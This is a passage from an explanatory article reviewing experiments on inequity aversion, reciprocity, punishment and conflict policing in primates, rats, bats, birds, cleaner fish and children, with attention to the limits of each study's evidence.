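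The researchers then compared trials in which a person handled better food, or a partner ate it, with trials in which neither happened. The odds of refusal were 67 percent higher when better food was involved (effect 0.513, p = 0.03). But in some of those trials the partner was also better off, so the comparison can't separate disappointment from inequity aversion. To separate the two, the researchers took only the trials in which the animals were shown better food and tested whether refusals were more likely when a partner was better off. The effect was −0.001 (p = 0.99).

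That last result is the strongest evidence against inequity aversion in these tests, because it isolates the partner's effect. The partner could still have an effect, since plausible values range from about 32 percent lower odds of refusal to about 41 percent higher. The researchers published their plan for the first comparison before collecting the data, but not for the two involving disappointment, so those two are more exploratory.

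The analysis also left out every dog study, even though dogs have often seemed to object to unequal rewards, because those studies usually count how many times a dog obeys before it stops. It also excluded experiments in which animals choose between equal and unequal rewards or work together for food. Averaging across species could hide a real effect in one of them. The seven missing datasets are less worrying, since only one came from a study that had reported inequity aversion. Only two of the studies had used both people and machines to give out the food, so we can't tell from the data whether animals are disappointed with the food or with the person.

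### Six bonobos

The combined data included only five bonobos, from a 2009 experiment that had found no inequity aversion across three ape species analyzed together. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) repeated that experiment with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. The bonobos traded plastic tubes for carrot or apple, while a partner got either the same food or a grape. Both kinds of food were visible throughout.

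The bonobos refused in only 57 of 1,138 trials, almost always by keeping the tube rather than rejecting the food, but they refused more often when the partner got grapes. Adding the bonobos from 2009 brought the data to nine animals and 2,027 trials, and the odds of completing a trade were 3.25 times as high when both animals got the same food. The effect was also significant in each dataset on its own. But the experiment had no condition in which the grape went to an empty room, so the refusals could also have come from disappointment at seeing someone hand over a grape, whether or not a partner received it.

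The researchers therefore also gave the same six bonobos Engelmann's test, with three getting food from a person and three from a machine. The bonobos refused in 45 of the 501 trials analyzed. They refused most often when a machine gave out the food and a partner was there to get the better piece. The odds of refusal were then roughly 19 times as high as with the machine and no partner, though with so few refusals the true figure could be far lower or higher.

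Disappointment with a person can't explain why bonobos refused food from a machine. Inequity aversion explains why they refused it more often when a partner benefited. But it also predicts that they would refuse more often with a partner when a person gave out the food, and they didn't, although they had in the trading experiment, which also involved a person. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation for this and that the second experiment only partly fits inequity aversion.

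The researchers also had to repeat the condition with a machine and no partner, because at first the bonobos couldn't see which piece of food was going to the empty room. As a result, all three bonobos in the machine group had their sessions with a partner first. The original, incomplete version gave similar results, which is reassuring, but three animals are too few to settle the matter. The experiments are a good reason to test more bonobos, and they show how an average over 18 species could miss an effect in one of them, but they don't outweigh the lack of a partner effect in the combined data.

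### What changes the response

Researchers have tested capuchins most often, and the results remain inconsistent. Schweinfurth and Call (2021), in *Capuchins (Sapajus apella) and their aversion to inequity*, found 17 studies with a median of eight monkeys each. Inequity aversion appeared in five of the ten experiments in which monkeys traded tokens, and in none of the five in which they got food without doing anything for it.

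Schweinfurth and Call think the disappointment hypothesis has trouble explaining why it matters whether a monkey has to work for its reward, because the better food is just as visible either way. But an animal may be more willing to turn down a disappointing reward if it has to work for it. Schweinfurth and Call also found that monkeys with access to food before or after testing were more likely to react to unequal rewards than monkeys on a restricted diet. Ritov and colleagues object that hunger should affect disappointment too, so it can't explain why the data support disappointment and not inequity aversion.

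Results also tended to be consistent within a laboratory but differ between laboratories. The differences could come from how the monkeys lived or how each team ran its experiments. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* (2025), a capuchin study, notes that the response seems to depend partly on apparently minor details of testing and housing.

Social experience may also matter. Brosnan and de Waal describe a group of captive chimpanzees that had lived together for more than 30 years and reacted far less to unequal rewards than a similarly housed group with a shorter history. In the bonobo trading experiment, animals that groomed each other more seemed to tolerate inequality better, but Radovanović and colleagues warn that this result was unstable. If these differences are real, animals may learn which partners' better rewards to tolerate, but the differences wouldn't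 show that animals learn to object to inequality itself. To test that, researchers would need to raise some animals with partners that share evenly and others with partners that don't, then give both groups the same test.

### Letting the animal choose

Choice tests let an animal make the outcome more equal, which it can't do when it can only accept or refuse. Oberliessen and Kalenscher describe an experiment in which a rat entered one of two compartments. In one, the rat and its partner each got one food pellet. In the other, the rat still got one, but its partner got three. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the equal option is worth 1 and the unequal one 1 − 2α, where α is how strongly the rat dislikes being behind. Since the rat gets one pellet either way, it should choose the equal option if it dislikes being behind even slightly.

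Some rats preferred the equal option when the partner was a real rat but not when it was a toy. If they had only been frustrated by pellets they couldn't reach, they should have avoided the unequal option at least as much with the toy, since the toy left its pellets in view. But the researchers had classed the rats as "inequity averse" or "inequity neutral" by how each responded to unequal rewards, so the preference among the averse rats is less striking than it sounds. Fletcher (2008) found that capuchins also preferred an equal outcome to one in which the partner got more.

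These animals may have wanted equality, or they may just have wanted their partners to have less. A choice in which the partner can get less than the animal does would help tell these motives apart. In the table, the first number is the animal's reward and the second is its partner's.

| What the animal wants | Choice between 1/1 and 1/3 | Choice between 1/1 and 1/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/1 | 1/1 |
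| More for its partner | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Less for its partner | 1/1 | 1/0 |

Only an animal that wants equal shares picks 1/1 in both kinds of choice. Oberliessen and Kalenscher call for experiments that give the same individuals both kinds, which would also show whether animals that dislike getting less than a partner tend to dislike getting more.

Other experiments make animals work together for unequal rewards. The Japanese macaques in *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* (2021) were more likely to show stress or aggression after a joint task if they got the smaller reward than if both partners got the same. Getting the larger reward had no such effect. The researchers could not fully rule out that the macaques were upset because they had expected the larger reward. Brosnan and de Waal mention pairs of chimpanzees that could work for either five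 pieces of food each or ten for one and one for the other. The pairs settled on the equal split in almost half the trials, although dominant animals preferred the chance of ten. The subordinate chimpanzee had a selfish reason to hold out for the equal split, since it would get five pieces instead of one.

### Being paid more than a partner

Evidence that animals object to getting more than a partner is scarcer. In one experiment that Brosnan and de Waal describe, chimpanzees reacted negatively to getting the better reward as well as the worse one. As of their 2014 review, they knew of such evidence only in chimpanzees and humans. Oberliessen and Kalenscher count more species, including rats and capuchins, but they include experiments in which an animal chooses between one reward each (1/1) and one for itself alone (1/0). A generous animal would pick 1/1 as readily as one that objects to getting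 more.

One set of capuchin experiments looks more like generosity. Schweinfurth and Call report that capuchins paired with a lower-ranking partner preferred equal shares to getting more than the partner. When they could only give the partner more or less than they got themselves, they gave it more. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that being behind is at least as bad as being ahead. The capuchins stopped favoring equal shares when an opaque screen hid the lower-ranking partner, and a follow-up experiment reproduced the preference only when both monkeys had helped to get the food.

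The ultimatum game could provide better evidence, because an ape that refuses an unfair offer also deprives its partner. Jensen and colleagues tried the game with chimpanzees in 2007, and Kaiser and colleagues tried it with chimpanzees and bonobos in 2012. Neither experiment found that the apes were averse to getting less or more than their partners. In the 2007 experiment, the chimpanzees making offers tended to share as little as they could.

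Proctor and colleagues got a different result in 2013 with a simpler version of the ultimatum game. A chimpanzee chose between two colored tokens, one for an equal split and the other for a split in its own favor. It passed the chosen token to its partner, who had to hand it to the experimenter before either got any food. The chimpanzees chose the equal split more often when they needed the partner's cooperation than when they didn't, and so did children aged three to five. Brosnan and de Waal, who favor this version, argue that the earlier games differed too much from the one used with humans.

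No chimpanzee in Proctor's experiment refused an offer, so the results don't show that a chimpanzee will give up food to stop a partner from getting more. But some spat water at a selfish partner or hit the partition. Brosnan and de Waal suggest that an ape may share equally to prevent such protests and keep its partner cooperating. The chimpanzees' choices fit that explanation better than a dislike of getting more than a partner, because that dislike would have given them a reason to share equally even when the partner had no say.

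## Do animals return favors?

A chimpanzee that offers an equal split to keep its partner cooperating gets its food within moments. Many favors between animals are returned only after days or months, and some never are. An animal that accepted help and never gave any would seem to do best, so it is puzzling that natural selection hasn't favored freeloaders everywhere. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that helping can benefit the helper if animals help those that helped them before and stop helping those that give nothing back. Biologists call this direct reciprocity.

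Suppose two animals meet repeatedly, and each time each can give the other some food. The giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so if both give, each gains 2 per meeting. If one takes without giving, it gains 3 at the first meeting, but a partner that follows Trivers's rule then gives it nothing more. Let *w* be the chance, after each meeting, that the two will meet again. Two animals that follow the rule can expect 1/(1 − *w*) meetings, for a total gain of 2/(1 − *w*) each. This is more than the freeloader's 3 if *w* is greater than ⅓, the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

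| Chance of meeting again | Expected meetings | Each reciprocator's total | Freeloader's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

A habit of helping former helpers will spread if animals that have it leave more offspring, whatever they think or feel, so no animal has to do this arithmetic.

In the game theory strategy called tit for tat, a player helps at the first meeting and then copies whatever the partner did last. Carter (2015), in *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, argues that researchers took this game too literally by looking for strict turn-taking over short periods, when animals may repay one kind of favor with another and take a long time to do it.

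### Starlings that swap roles

Superb starlings in Kenya live in groups that include both relatives and non-relatives. Birds that aren't breeding feed other birds' chicks and guard their nests. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) covers 563 helpers in nine groups through 40 breeding seasons over 20 years. The helpers favored relatives but often helped non-relatives, even on days when a relative also had a nest.

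Most birds switched between breeding and helping during their lives, so a bird could help at another's nest and later get help from that bird at its own. Of the 528 pairs that could trade help this way, 142 did. On average, 272 days passed between the help a bird gave and the help it received. After accounting for kinship, the researchers found that birds in these pairs helped each other at a rate 169 percent higher than other pairs did (plausible range about 68 to 335 percent). Birds that had moved in from other groups accounted for most of the pattern. The researchers needed 27 seasons of data to detect it, but only three to detect the preference for relatives.

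The analysis counted a pair as reciprocating if each bird had helped the other at any time in the study. Two birds that got along for some other reason would also have helped each other, so the records don't show that one favor caused the next. To show that, an experimenter has to control who helps whom.

### Rats that choose their helpers

In the standard rat experiment, a rat pulls a stick attached to a tray, which brings food to a neighboring rat but none to itself. Schneeberger, Dietz and Taborsky (2012) tested 14 rats this way in *Reciprocal cooperation between unrelated rats depends on cost to donor and benefit* and found that the rats gave more food to partners that had fed them than to partners that hadn't. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a review, notes that rats also return grooming without training, which helps answer critics who object that the food task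 is artificial and has to be taught.

In *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help*, Engelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky (2024) combined this approach with a rescue. They put each of 19 female rats in a closed tube twice in one day, each time with a different cagemate outside. One cagemate could open the door, after which the two rats could pull in a tray of food together. The other faced a locked door and pulled in food for itself. Three hours later, all three rats met in a cage with a tray that took two rats to move. The rats made 48 percent more joint pulls (p = 0.03) with the partner that had been able to free them, and they started pulling sooner with that partner.

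The joint pulls fed both rats, so the experiment shows which partner a rat prefers to work with, not whether it will give something up to return a favor. The preferred partner had also spent more time with the rat and shared a meal with it. If that partner didn't open the door within five minutes, the experimenter opened it. The other partner had no way to help, so it had never refused. In a separate experiment, nine rats worked with a sister about as often as with an unrelated cagemate, but that sample is too small to show that kinship makes no difference.

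Rats also respond to what a partner gives them. In *Assessment of help value affects reciprocation in Norway rats* (Enghelhardt, Paulsson and Taborsky, 2023), one partner sent a rat small pieces of cheese and another sent large pieces of carrot, which contained more calories. All the rats preferred cheese. One or two days later, the rats could send oat flakes to each partner. Among partners they had not met before, they sent flakes about one and a half times as often to the one that had sent cheese. Rats that had been hungry when they received the food did not repay these partners more, although the researchers had expected them to.

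### Vampire bats that share blood

A vampire bat dies after about three days without blood, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate some for one that hasn't. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson made this a textbook example of reciprocity. His paper *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* reported that sharing in the wild depended both on kinship and on how much opportunity the bats had to return the favor. But 95 percent of the sharing he saw was between close relatives, and most of it was mothers feeding their pups.

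Carter and Wilkinson later worked with a captive colony in which all the bats knew one another. Forty-eight times over two years, they kept one of 20 bats hungry for a day, returned it to the others and recorded which of them fed it. The best predictor of how much food a bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat, which was 8.5 times as important as kinship. Donors started the exchanges more often than the hungry bats did, so begging doesn't explain the sharing. *Food sharing in vampire bats* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) also reports that 64 percent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated, close to the 67 percent expected if bats ignored kinship.

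These are still correlations. *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) says that proof of reciprocity would require testing whether bats cut back on feeding a partner that can't return the favor. Carter tried this with seven pairs of females that had fed each other before. Three times over three weeks, he prevented the bats in each pair from feeding each other. Afterwards they fed each other about as much as before, averaging 21 seconds less.

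This suggests that bats don't play strict tit for tat, but the estimate is imprecise. The true change could be anywhere from a drop of 177 seconds to a rise of 136, and losing its regular donor for a night reduced a bat's feeding time by only about 227 seconds. Four of the seven pairs were mothers and daughters, which may feed each other whether or not the favor is returned. As with the locked-out rats, no bat had refused to share.

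Vampire bats that start as strangers seem to build up to sharing food. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) put unfamiliar females together and saw pairs groom each other more and more before one first fed the other. Grooming takes little effort, so a bat can find out what a new partner is like before it risks a meal.

### Dogs and monkeys

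McGetrick, Fux and colleagues (2024), in *Do pet dogs reciprocate the receipt of food from familiar and unfamiliar*, tested 24 pet dogs with a button that released food into the next enclosure. Each dog met one partner that had learned to press the button and another that never pressed it. When the dogs could press the button themselves, they pressed no more often for the helpful partner. They also pressed just as often when the next enclosure was empty or the dispenser was switched off, so they may not have understood that pressing fed anyone. The experiment therefore can't show whether dogs return favors.

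In two earlier experiments, military dogs did give more food to dogs that had fed them, and in one they used a different action from the one their partner had used. The military dogs had trained for 14 to 19 days, compared with at most three sessions for the pet dogs, and had practiced swapping roles with a partner. The longer training may have helped them understand the apparatus or taught them to take turns.

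Results from monkeys depend on the setting. *Short-Term Reciprocity in Macaque's Social Decision-Making* notes that free-ranging primates return many kinds of favor, though rarely food, while monkeys in several controlled experiments showed no sign of reciprocity. Carter describes an experiment with wild vervet monkeys that used grooming, a favor monkeys do naturally. Researchers made a low-ranking female the only one able to open a food container for her group, and she began to receive much more grooming relative to what she gave. When a second female could open a container too, the first female's ratio of grooming received to grooming given fell by about half. A second provider shouldn't have made so much difference if the monkeys had been repaying a debt, so they seem to have been grooming to win over whoever was useful.

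### From a good mood to a ledger

In *Reciprocity*, Schweinfurth and Call (2019) reviewed the mental processes that could lead animals to return favors. Reciprocity can also occur without any mental process, as when plants and the fungi on their roots exchange nutrients and each supplies more to partners that supply more. Animals could use any of the four rules below, ordered by how much memory they require.

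| Rule | What the animal has to remember | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Help anyone after being helped | That someone helped it recently | Whoever comes next |
| Help a partner that was nice last time | Who the partner was and how the last meeting went | A recent helper, even one that was unhelpful before |
| Help a partner it is attached to | How it feels about the partner | An old companion, even after a missed favor |
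| Keep a tally | Who gave how much, and what it has given back | A partner it still owes |

Experimenters test for the first rule by changing the partner. In Rutte and Taborsky (2007), *Generalized Reciprocity in Rats*, female rats pulled more often for an unknown partner if other rats had recently helped them. But females do more for a partner that has helped them personally, and males return favors only to such partners. The starlings don't seem to follow the first rule either, since how much one bird helped another was predicted better by the help it had received from that bird than by the total help it had received from its group.

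Liking a partner is different from being in a good mood near it. In one experiment that Schweinfurth and Call describe, rats did not repay a rat that had merely been present when food arrived from elsewhere. Schweinfurth and Call suggest that an animal could come to like a partner through classical conditioning, as Pavlov's dogs came to associate a signal with food. A rat would then learn from experience which partners to help, while its readiness to help partners it likes could be inherited.

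Rats appear to base their help mainly on their last meeting with a partner. But in the cheese experiment, some partners had been unhelpful in another experiment six to nine weeks earlier, and rats helped these partners about 40 percent less than new ones, even though both kinds of partner had just fed them. The rats may have remembered the old refusals, but these were also the only partners they already knew, so familiarity could explain the difference.

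Vampire bats fit the attachment rule better, because their exchanges balance out over long periods and continue despite a few missed meals. Capuchins may use both rules. In pairs, they shared more food with a partner that had just shared with them, but when they could choose between two partners, they favored the one they were closer to.

The evidence that animals keep a tally of favors is weakest. Schweinfurth and Call concluded that neither rats nor bats match the amount they give to the amount they got. Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky later found that rats can (*Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, 2021). Their rats met four partners on four consecutive days, and on the fifth day they closely matched the help that one of the four had given. A tally would explain this, but so would liking generous partners more. To tell which is right, researchers could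 let a rat repay a partner in full and see whether it then stops helping. People keep tallies with strangers and business partners, but rarely with friends.

### Helping for a by-product

An animal may also help another because it benefits when the other survives or does well, even if the other never does anything in return. Biologists call this pseudo-reciprocity. Starlings in larger groups survive better and raise more young, so a bird that feeds a neighbor's chicks may gain simply by having more group mates. If the neighbor helps for the same reason, the two birds will appear to be exchanging favors, although neither is responding to the other's help.

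Earl and colleagues could test one version of this idea, that starlings help only to enlarge the group. The birds had clear favorites among the non-relatives they helped, which this version doesn't predict. Mating prospects can't explain all of the exchanges either, since about half of the reciprocating pairs were of the same sex. Still, the researchers say pseudo-reciprocity is hard to exclude because one can always think of another by-product, such as access to a future breeding position or to resources. They add that both processes may operate at once. A bird can benefit from its partner's survival and also gradually favor partners that help more.

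An experiment can separate reciprocity from by-product benefits by changing whether a partner helps while keeping the possible by-products the same. Carter describes experiments with pied flycatchers, small birds that gather to harass owls near their nests. Researchers put a model owl at one pair's nest while holding a second pair captive, so that only a third pair could come to help. When both neighbors later had owls at their nests, the first pair went to help the third pair in 30 of 32 trials.

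The response depended on the distance between nests. When nests were only 20 to 24 meters apart, birds joined in whether or not their neighbors had helped before, presumably because an owl that close threatened their own nest. At 69 to 84 meters, they helped only neighbors that had helped them. Help as a by-product of birds protecting their own nests explains the first result, but it doesn't explain well why more distant birds helped selectively.

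In another experiment, the researchers removed a neighboring pair but played recordings of its alarm calls, so the pair seemed to be at home but unwilling to come. The birds later helped such neighbors in 2 of 20 trials, compared with 20 of 21 when the neighbors had been away and silent. So flycatchers seem to distinguish a neighbor that wouldn't help from one that couldn't, which the rat and bat experiments didn't test. *Game theory in biology*, a review, is more skeptical, noting that birds that join late run less risk and gain more from driving the predator away, and that other species often join too. These points explain why birds join at all, but not why they would stay away from neighbors that had seemed unwilling.

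### Repaying without owing

All four rules produce behavior that looks like following the principle "one ought to repay", but none requires an animal to think that it ought to do anything. A rat that likes whoever fed it last will reliably repay favors, even to a partner it will never meet again, so generosity with no prospect of a return wouldn't show a sense of obligation either. A flycatcher that ignores an unhelpful neighbor may just be avoiding giving help that is unlikely to be returned.

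A bystander's reaction would be better evidence. If A feeds B, and B later has food but gives A none, a third animal that believed in repayment might protest even though it had lost nothing. The experiment would also need a control in which A had never fed B. If the bystander protested just as much there, it would be objecting to stinginess rather than to an unpaid debt.

The nearest results come from monkeys watching people. *Reduced childhood social attention in autism model marmosets predicts impaired social skills* reports that ordinary marmosets reacted negatively to a person who had failed to reciprocate with someone else, as measured by whether they accepted food from that person. *The Origin of Social Evaluation, Social Eavesdropping, Reputation Formation, Image Scoring* describes an experiment in which capuchins avoided taking food from a person who had refused to help another, but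 didn't prefer a person who had helped. In both cases the monkeys were choosing whom they would deal with. Someone who treats others badly may treat a monkey badly too, so the monkey has a selfish reason to stay away.

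## Do animals punish, and on whose behalf?

The capuchins only declined to deal with an unhelpful person, whereas an animal that punishes accepts some loss or risk, such as spending effort or getting into a fight, to harm an individual that did something wrong. The punisher is the victim in second-party punishment and a bystander in third-party punishment. Bystanders also sometimes break up fights without taking sides, which primatologists call policing.

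Retaliating may deter a thief from robbing the victim again, so victims have an obvious reason to do it even if they care about no one else. Bystanders may have lost nothing, so if they punish or police, they could be acting out of concern for the victim, for a standard of conduct or for peace in the group. They could also have less obvious selfish reasons.

The distinction between punishing for oneself and punishing for others is informative in people too. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017) studied people who rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Those who also punished players for mistreating someone else tended to be generous in other games, while those who punished only on their own behalf tended to be selfish. Their rejections alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

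Many animals retaliate. According to the review *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment*, chimpanzees may attack allies that failed to back them in a confrontation, and macaques that find good food without calling the others are more likely to face group aggression. Female vervet monkeys that lose food to another monkey will seek out and attack that monkey's relatives, which looks more like feuding than enforcing a rule. In each case, the attackers may have lost something themselves.

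### A table that collapses

*Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007) reports experiments in which a captive chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table with food on it, dropping the food out of every chimpanzee's reach. The percentages below come from two news reports, Live Science's *The Bright Side of Spite Revealed* and Kenneally's *Simian crime and punishment*.

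| Situation of the chimpanzee with the rope | How often it collapsed the table |
|---|---|
| It was eating from the table | Almost never |
| It could see the food but not reach it | About 30% |
| It could not reach the food, and another chimpanzee was eating it | About 30% |
| Another chimpanzee had pulled the food away from it | About 50% |

The 30 percent rate was the same whether or not another chimpanzee was eating, so it probably reflects frustration. Theft raised the rate by about 20 percentage points.

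This is also a better test of inequity aversion than offering a monkey cucumber, because the chimpanzee could cancel its partner's gain. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a chimpanzee with nothing has a utility of −4α when it watches another eat a meal worth 4, where α is how much it dislikes having less. Pulling the rope raises this to 0, so a chimpanzee that disliked having less should have collapsed the table more often when another was eating than when nobody was. The chimpanzees responded to how the other animal had got the food, and apparently not to its having more.

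### When someone else is robbed

Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012), in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, tested whether chimpanzees would punish a thief for stealing from another chimpanzee. National Geographic's *Unlike humans, chimpanzees only punish when they’ve been personally wronged* describes the setup. Thirteen chimpanzees took turns as victim, thief and bystander, in three cages around a central space. The victim moved five sliders to work food down through a puzzle box. Before the victim could eat, the thief could pull the food away with a rope. The bystander could pull another rope to open a trapdoor in front of the thief and drop the stolen food out of reach, but could never get the food itself.

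Bystanders seldom opened the trapdoor, and they did so no more often after a theft than after the experimenter had taken the food away. They were also no more likely to open it when the victim was a close relative. Dominant chimpanzees, which intervene in fights in ordinary life, were no more likely than subordinates to punish on another's behalf. However, dominant chimpanzees did punish subordinates that stole from them, so at least some of the animals understood how to deprive a thief of food.

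Frans de Waal objected that an animal may fail to do something for many reasons besides being unable to do it. He doubted that chimpanzees often have occasion to take away another's food without getting it themselves, and he wanted to see what uninformed people would do in the same setup. He also pointed out that early experiments had found no spontaneous helping or imitation in chimpanzees, but better ones later found both. Jensen replied that if chimpanzees do punish on others' behalf, it is odd that researchers see so little evidence of it.

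The theft of a snack may also be too small a wrong to provoke a bystander. Andrews and colleagues list reports of chimpanzees protesting and stepping in when others attacked an infant in their group. They also mention that captive chimpanzees looked longer at videos of infanticide than at videos of adults fighting. The interventions are stronger evidence than the looking times, which could reflect surprise or curiosity. But a chimpanzee that defends an infant may be protecting it without meaning to punish anyone.

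Scientific American's *Like Humans, Chimps Reward Cooperation and Punish Freeloaders* describes a task in which a group of chimpanzees had to work together for food. It reports that they cooperated 3,565 times in 94 hour-long sessions, and that in 14 cases, or about once every seven hours, a third chimpanzee, usually a dominant one, intervened. The interveners belonged to the group using the apparatus, so they may have had their own reasons to keep freeloaders away from it.

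Chimpanzees seem to respond to favors, as they do to thefts, mainly when they are affected themselves. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* reports that chimpanzees gave food to a partner that had apparently taken a risk on them, but not to chimpanzees they had seen benefiting someone else. Riedl's experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees don't readily punish food theft on another's behalf, but weaker evidence that they never would.

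### Cleaner fish and the disappearing client

Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, which biologists call clients. Cleaners prefer to eat the client's mucus, but clients tend to leave when bitten. Cleaners often work in pairs, and when the female bites a client, the larger male may chase her. He looks like a bystander punishing her on the client's behalf.

*Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2010) tested eight pairs with acrylic plates in place of clients. Each plate held fish flakes and some prawn, which the fish preferred. The researchers removed the plate as soon as a fish ate prawn, as a client leaves after a bite. Males chased females more often when the female had caused the plate's removal (p = 0.036).

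A minute later, the researchers put in another plate. Females that the male had chased were now less likely to eat prawn (p = 0.03), and the males got more to eat (p = 0.02). When a partition prevented the chase, the females ate prawn as readily as before and the males got no more to eat, so it was the chase that changed the females' behavior, not the loss of the first plate.

Raihani's explanation in the news report *Reluctant hero* (2010) is that "the male's dinner leaves if the female cheats." Chasing can therefore benefit the male even if he is simply angry about the lost meal. In Earthdive's *Punishment pays for cleaners*, Raihani adds that males often behave worse toward clients than females do, and females never punish them for it. If males punished females out of concern for clients, they would presumably stop biting clients themselves.

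The male is better described as a second victim than as a bystander. Researchers could test for any further motive by leaving the plate in place after the female eats prawn. If males chase females only because they lose food, they should then stop chasing.

It is also unclear what the females learn. In *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see* (McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues, 2021), females fed while the male waited behind a partition. On average, a female ate 4.5 flakes before going for the prawn when the partition was transparent and 3.6 when it was opaque. The difference was larger in females whose partners punished more. The opaque partition also hid the male from the female, so she may have been responding to his absence rather than to what he could see. Either way, she had not learned to leave prawn alone. The young monkey that grabs food while the adult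 is asleep behaves similarly, and a computer program trained with penalties could do the same.

Males chased females that had cheated, whether or not the males had been able to see the cheating. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that females behave differently after cheating and that males notice the change.

### Chimpanzees that break up fights

Policing is more likely to show a wider concern, because the animal that steps in gets no food and backs neither side. For *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012) watched 11 chimpanzees for nearly 600 hours at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland. Three females had recently joined the group, and a younger male was displacing the top-ranking one. Those two males policed 69 of the 438 conflicts, and no other chimpanzee policed any. In 31 cases, a male walked up and stood nearby. In most of the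 others, he ran between the opponents. Sixty of the 69 fights stopped at once, and the males faced aggression only once.

The researchers compared three explanations.

| Benefit to the animal that polices | Who should police | Which fights |
|---|---|---|
| A stable group | High-ranking males and females | Any fight likely to escalate |
| Keeping its rank | High-ranking males | Fights between males |
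| Keeping females in the group | High-ranking males | Fights between females |

In Gossau, the males policed fights between females, between males, and between the sexes roughly in proportion to how often each occurred. They were much more likely to step in when more than two chimpanzees were fighting. The younger male preferred to police fights between males, but he policed only three of them. In two of three other zoos, high-ranking females policed too. These findings fit the first explanation best.

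The evidence that policing increases when a group is unstable is weaker. At Chester Zoo, observers recorded seven policed fights out of about 4,000 in an unstable period and none out of 256 in a stable one. Even at the unstable period's rate, fewer than one policed fight would be expected in the stable period. At Arnhem, the corresponding counts were 10 out of 376 and 3 out of 365, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in ten. Instability also can't explain why policing was so much more common in Gossau than in Chester. The Chester figures include only physical interventions, but counting only those in Gossau still gives a rate of about 8 percent, more than 40 times Chester's.

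A blog post, University of Pennsylvania's *Impartial Chimps?*, questions whether a chimpanzee would turn on a close ally. In Gossau, the presence of a male's close companion in a fight had no detectable effect on policing. But the researchers counted only impartial interventions as policing, so joining a fight to help a friend, which chimpanzees commonly do, didn't count. The 69 cases therefore show only that these males were sometimes impartial.

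Rank could matter more broadly than the table shows. A male that stops a fight between two females shows onlookers that he can stop fights. The three newcomers never policed, although they included high-ranking, large-bodied females. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that the rest of the group had not fully accepted the newcomers, that the newcomers didn't yet regard the group as their own, or that they were busy with infants.

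Jensen has suggested that dominant chimpanzees may break up fights just because they find them annoying. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues think this unlikely because noisy fights are common and policing is rare. But the same argument could be made against concern for the group, since most fights went unpoliced. The large fights that attracted policing were probably also the loudest, which would fit Jensen's explanation. An experimenter could test it by giving a high-ranking male an easy way to get out of earshot, as Batson gave his volunteers a way to stop watching. A male that only wanted quiet would often leave instead of breaking up the fight.

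### Taking sides to keep the peace

Animals that take sides may also help keep the peace. In *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, Beisner and McCowan (2013) studied seven captive groups of rhesus macaques, each with more than 100 animals. Of more than 5,000 interventions, only 440 were impartial. About half supported a relative, which shared genes easily explain. The researchers were most interested in cases where a monkey supported an unrelated animal against a higher-ranking opponent, because the monkey had little obvious reason to help.

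Groups with more successful impartial interventions had fewer serious injuries, and groups in which monkeys more often supported unrelated subordinates had less severe aggression. Neither behavior seemed to help the interveners secure their rank. Outside the mating season, intervening didn't improve their chances of mating with the animal they had helped either. The highest-ranking monkeys ran little risk by stepping in.

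These results come from comparisons among only seven groups, and the researchers tested several kinds of intervention as predictors, so some of the associations could be due to chance. It may also be easier to intervene successfully in calmer groups. When macaques took sides between non-relatives, they backed the dominant animal almost twice as often as the subordinate (1,462 times versus 781). Any general sympathy they have for the weaker party isn't strong enough to show in these totals.

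Removing the animals that police gives stronger evidence of what policing causes than comparing groups does. Jessica Flack and her colleagues did this in 2006 with the policing males in a group of pigtailed macaques. Beisner and McCowan cite the pigtailed macaque research as evidence that policing reduces conflict and lets group members build larger and more varied social networks. Still, removing powerful males also removes their other relationships and may open their positions to rivals, so the loss of policing may not explain everything that changes.

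Even if policing benefits the whole group, we can't tell from that why a monkey does it. High-ranking animals have the most to lose from upheaval, and they can stop a fight at the least risk. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues suggest that the animals that police may simply want peace. That is possible, but the studies measured who intervened and what happened next, and animals that wanted to keep their rank would show much of the same behavior.

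### Four-year-olds and dolls

Children do take the side of a wronged third party, at least in stories. Kenward and Östh (2012), in *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, showed 32 Swedish children scenes in which one child doll attacked another without provocation. An adult doll then took away sweets and television from either the attacker or the victim. The experimenters replayed the scene up to the attack and let the child decide what the adult doll did next.

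| Whom the adult doll had punished | Child punished or scolded the attacker | Child punished or scolded the victim |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | 34% of trials | 0% |
| The victim | 22% of trials | 14% |

After seeing an adult doll punish the victim, some children copied the doll (14 percent), but more often they changed the story and punished the attacker (22 percent). Kenward and Östh conclude that the tendency to punish wrongdoers is stronger than the tendency to copy adults. That difference alone is weak support for their conclusion, but the children clearly preferred to punish the attacker across both kinds of story. Half of the children never punished or scolded anyone.

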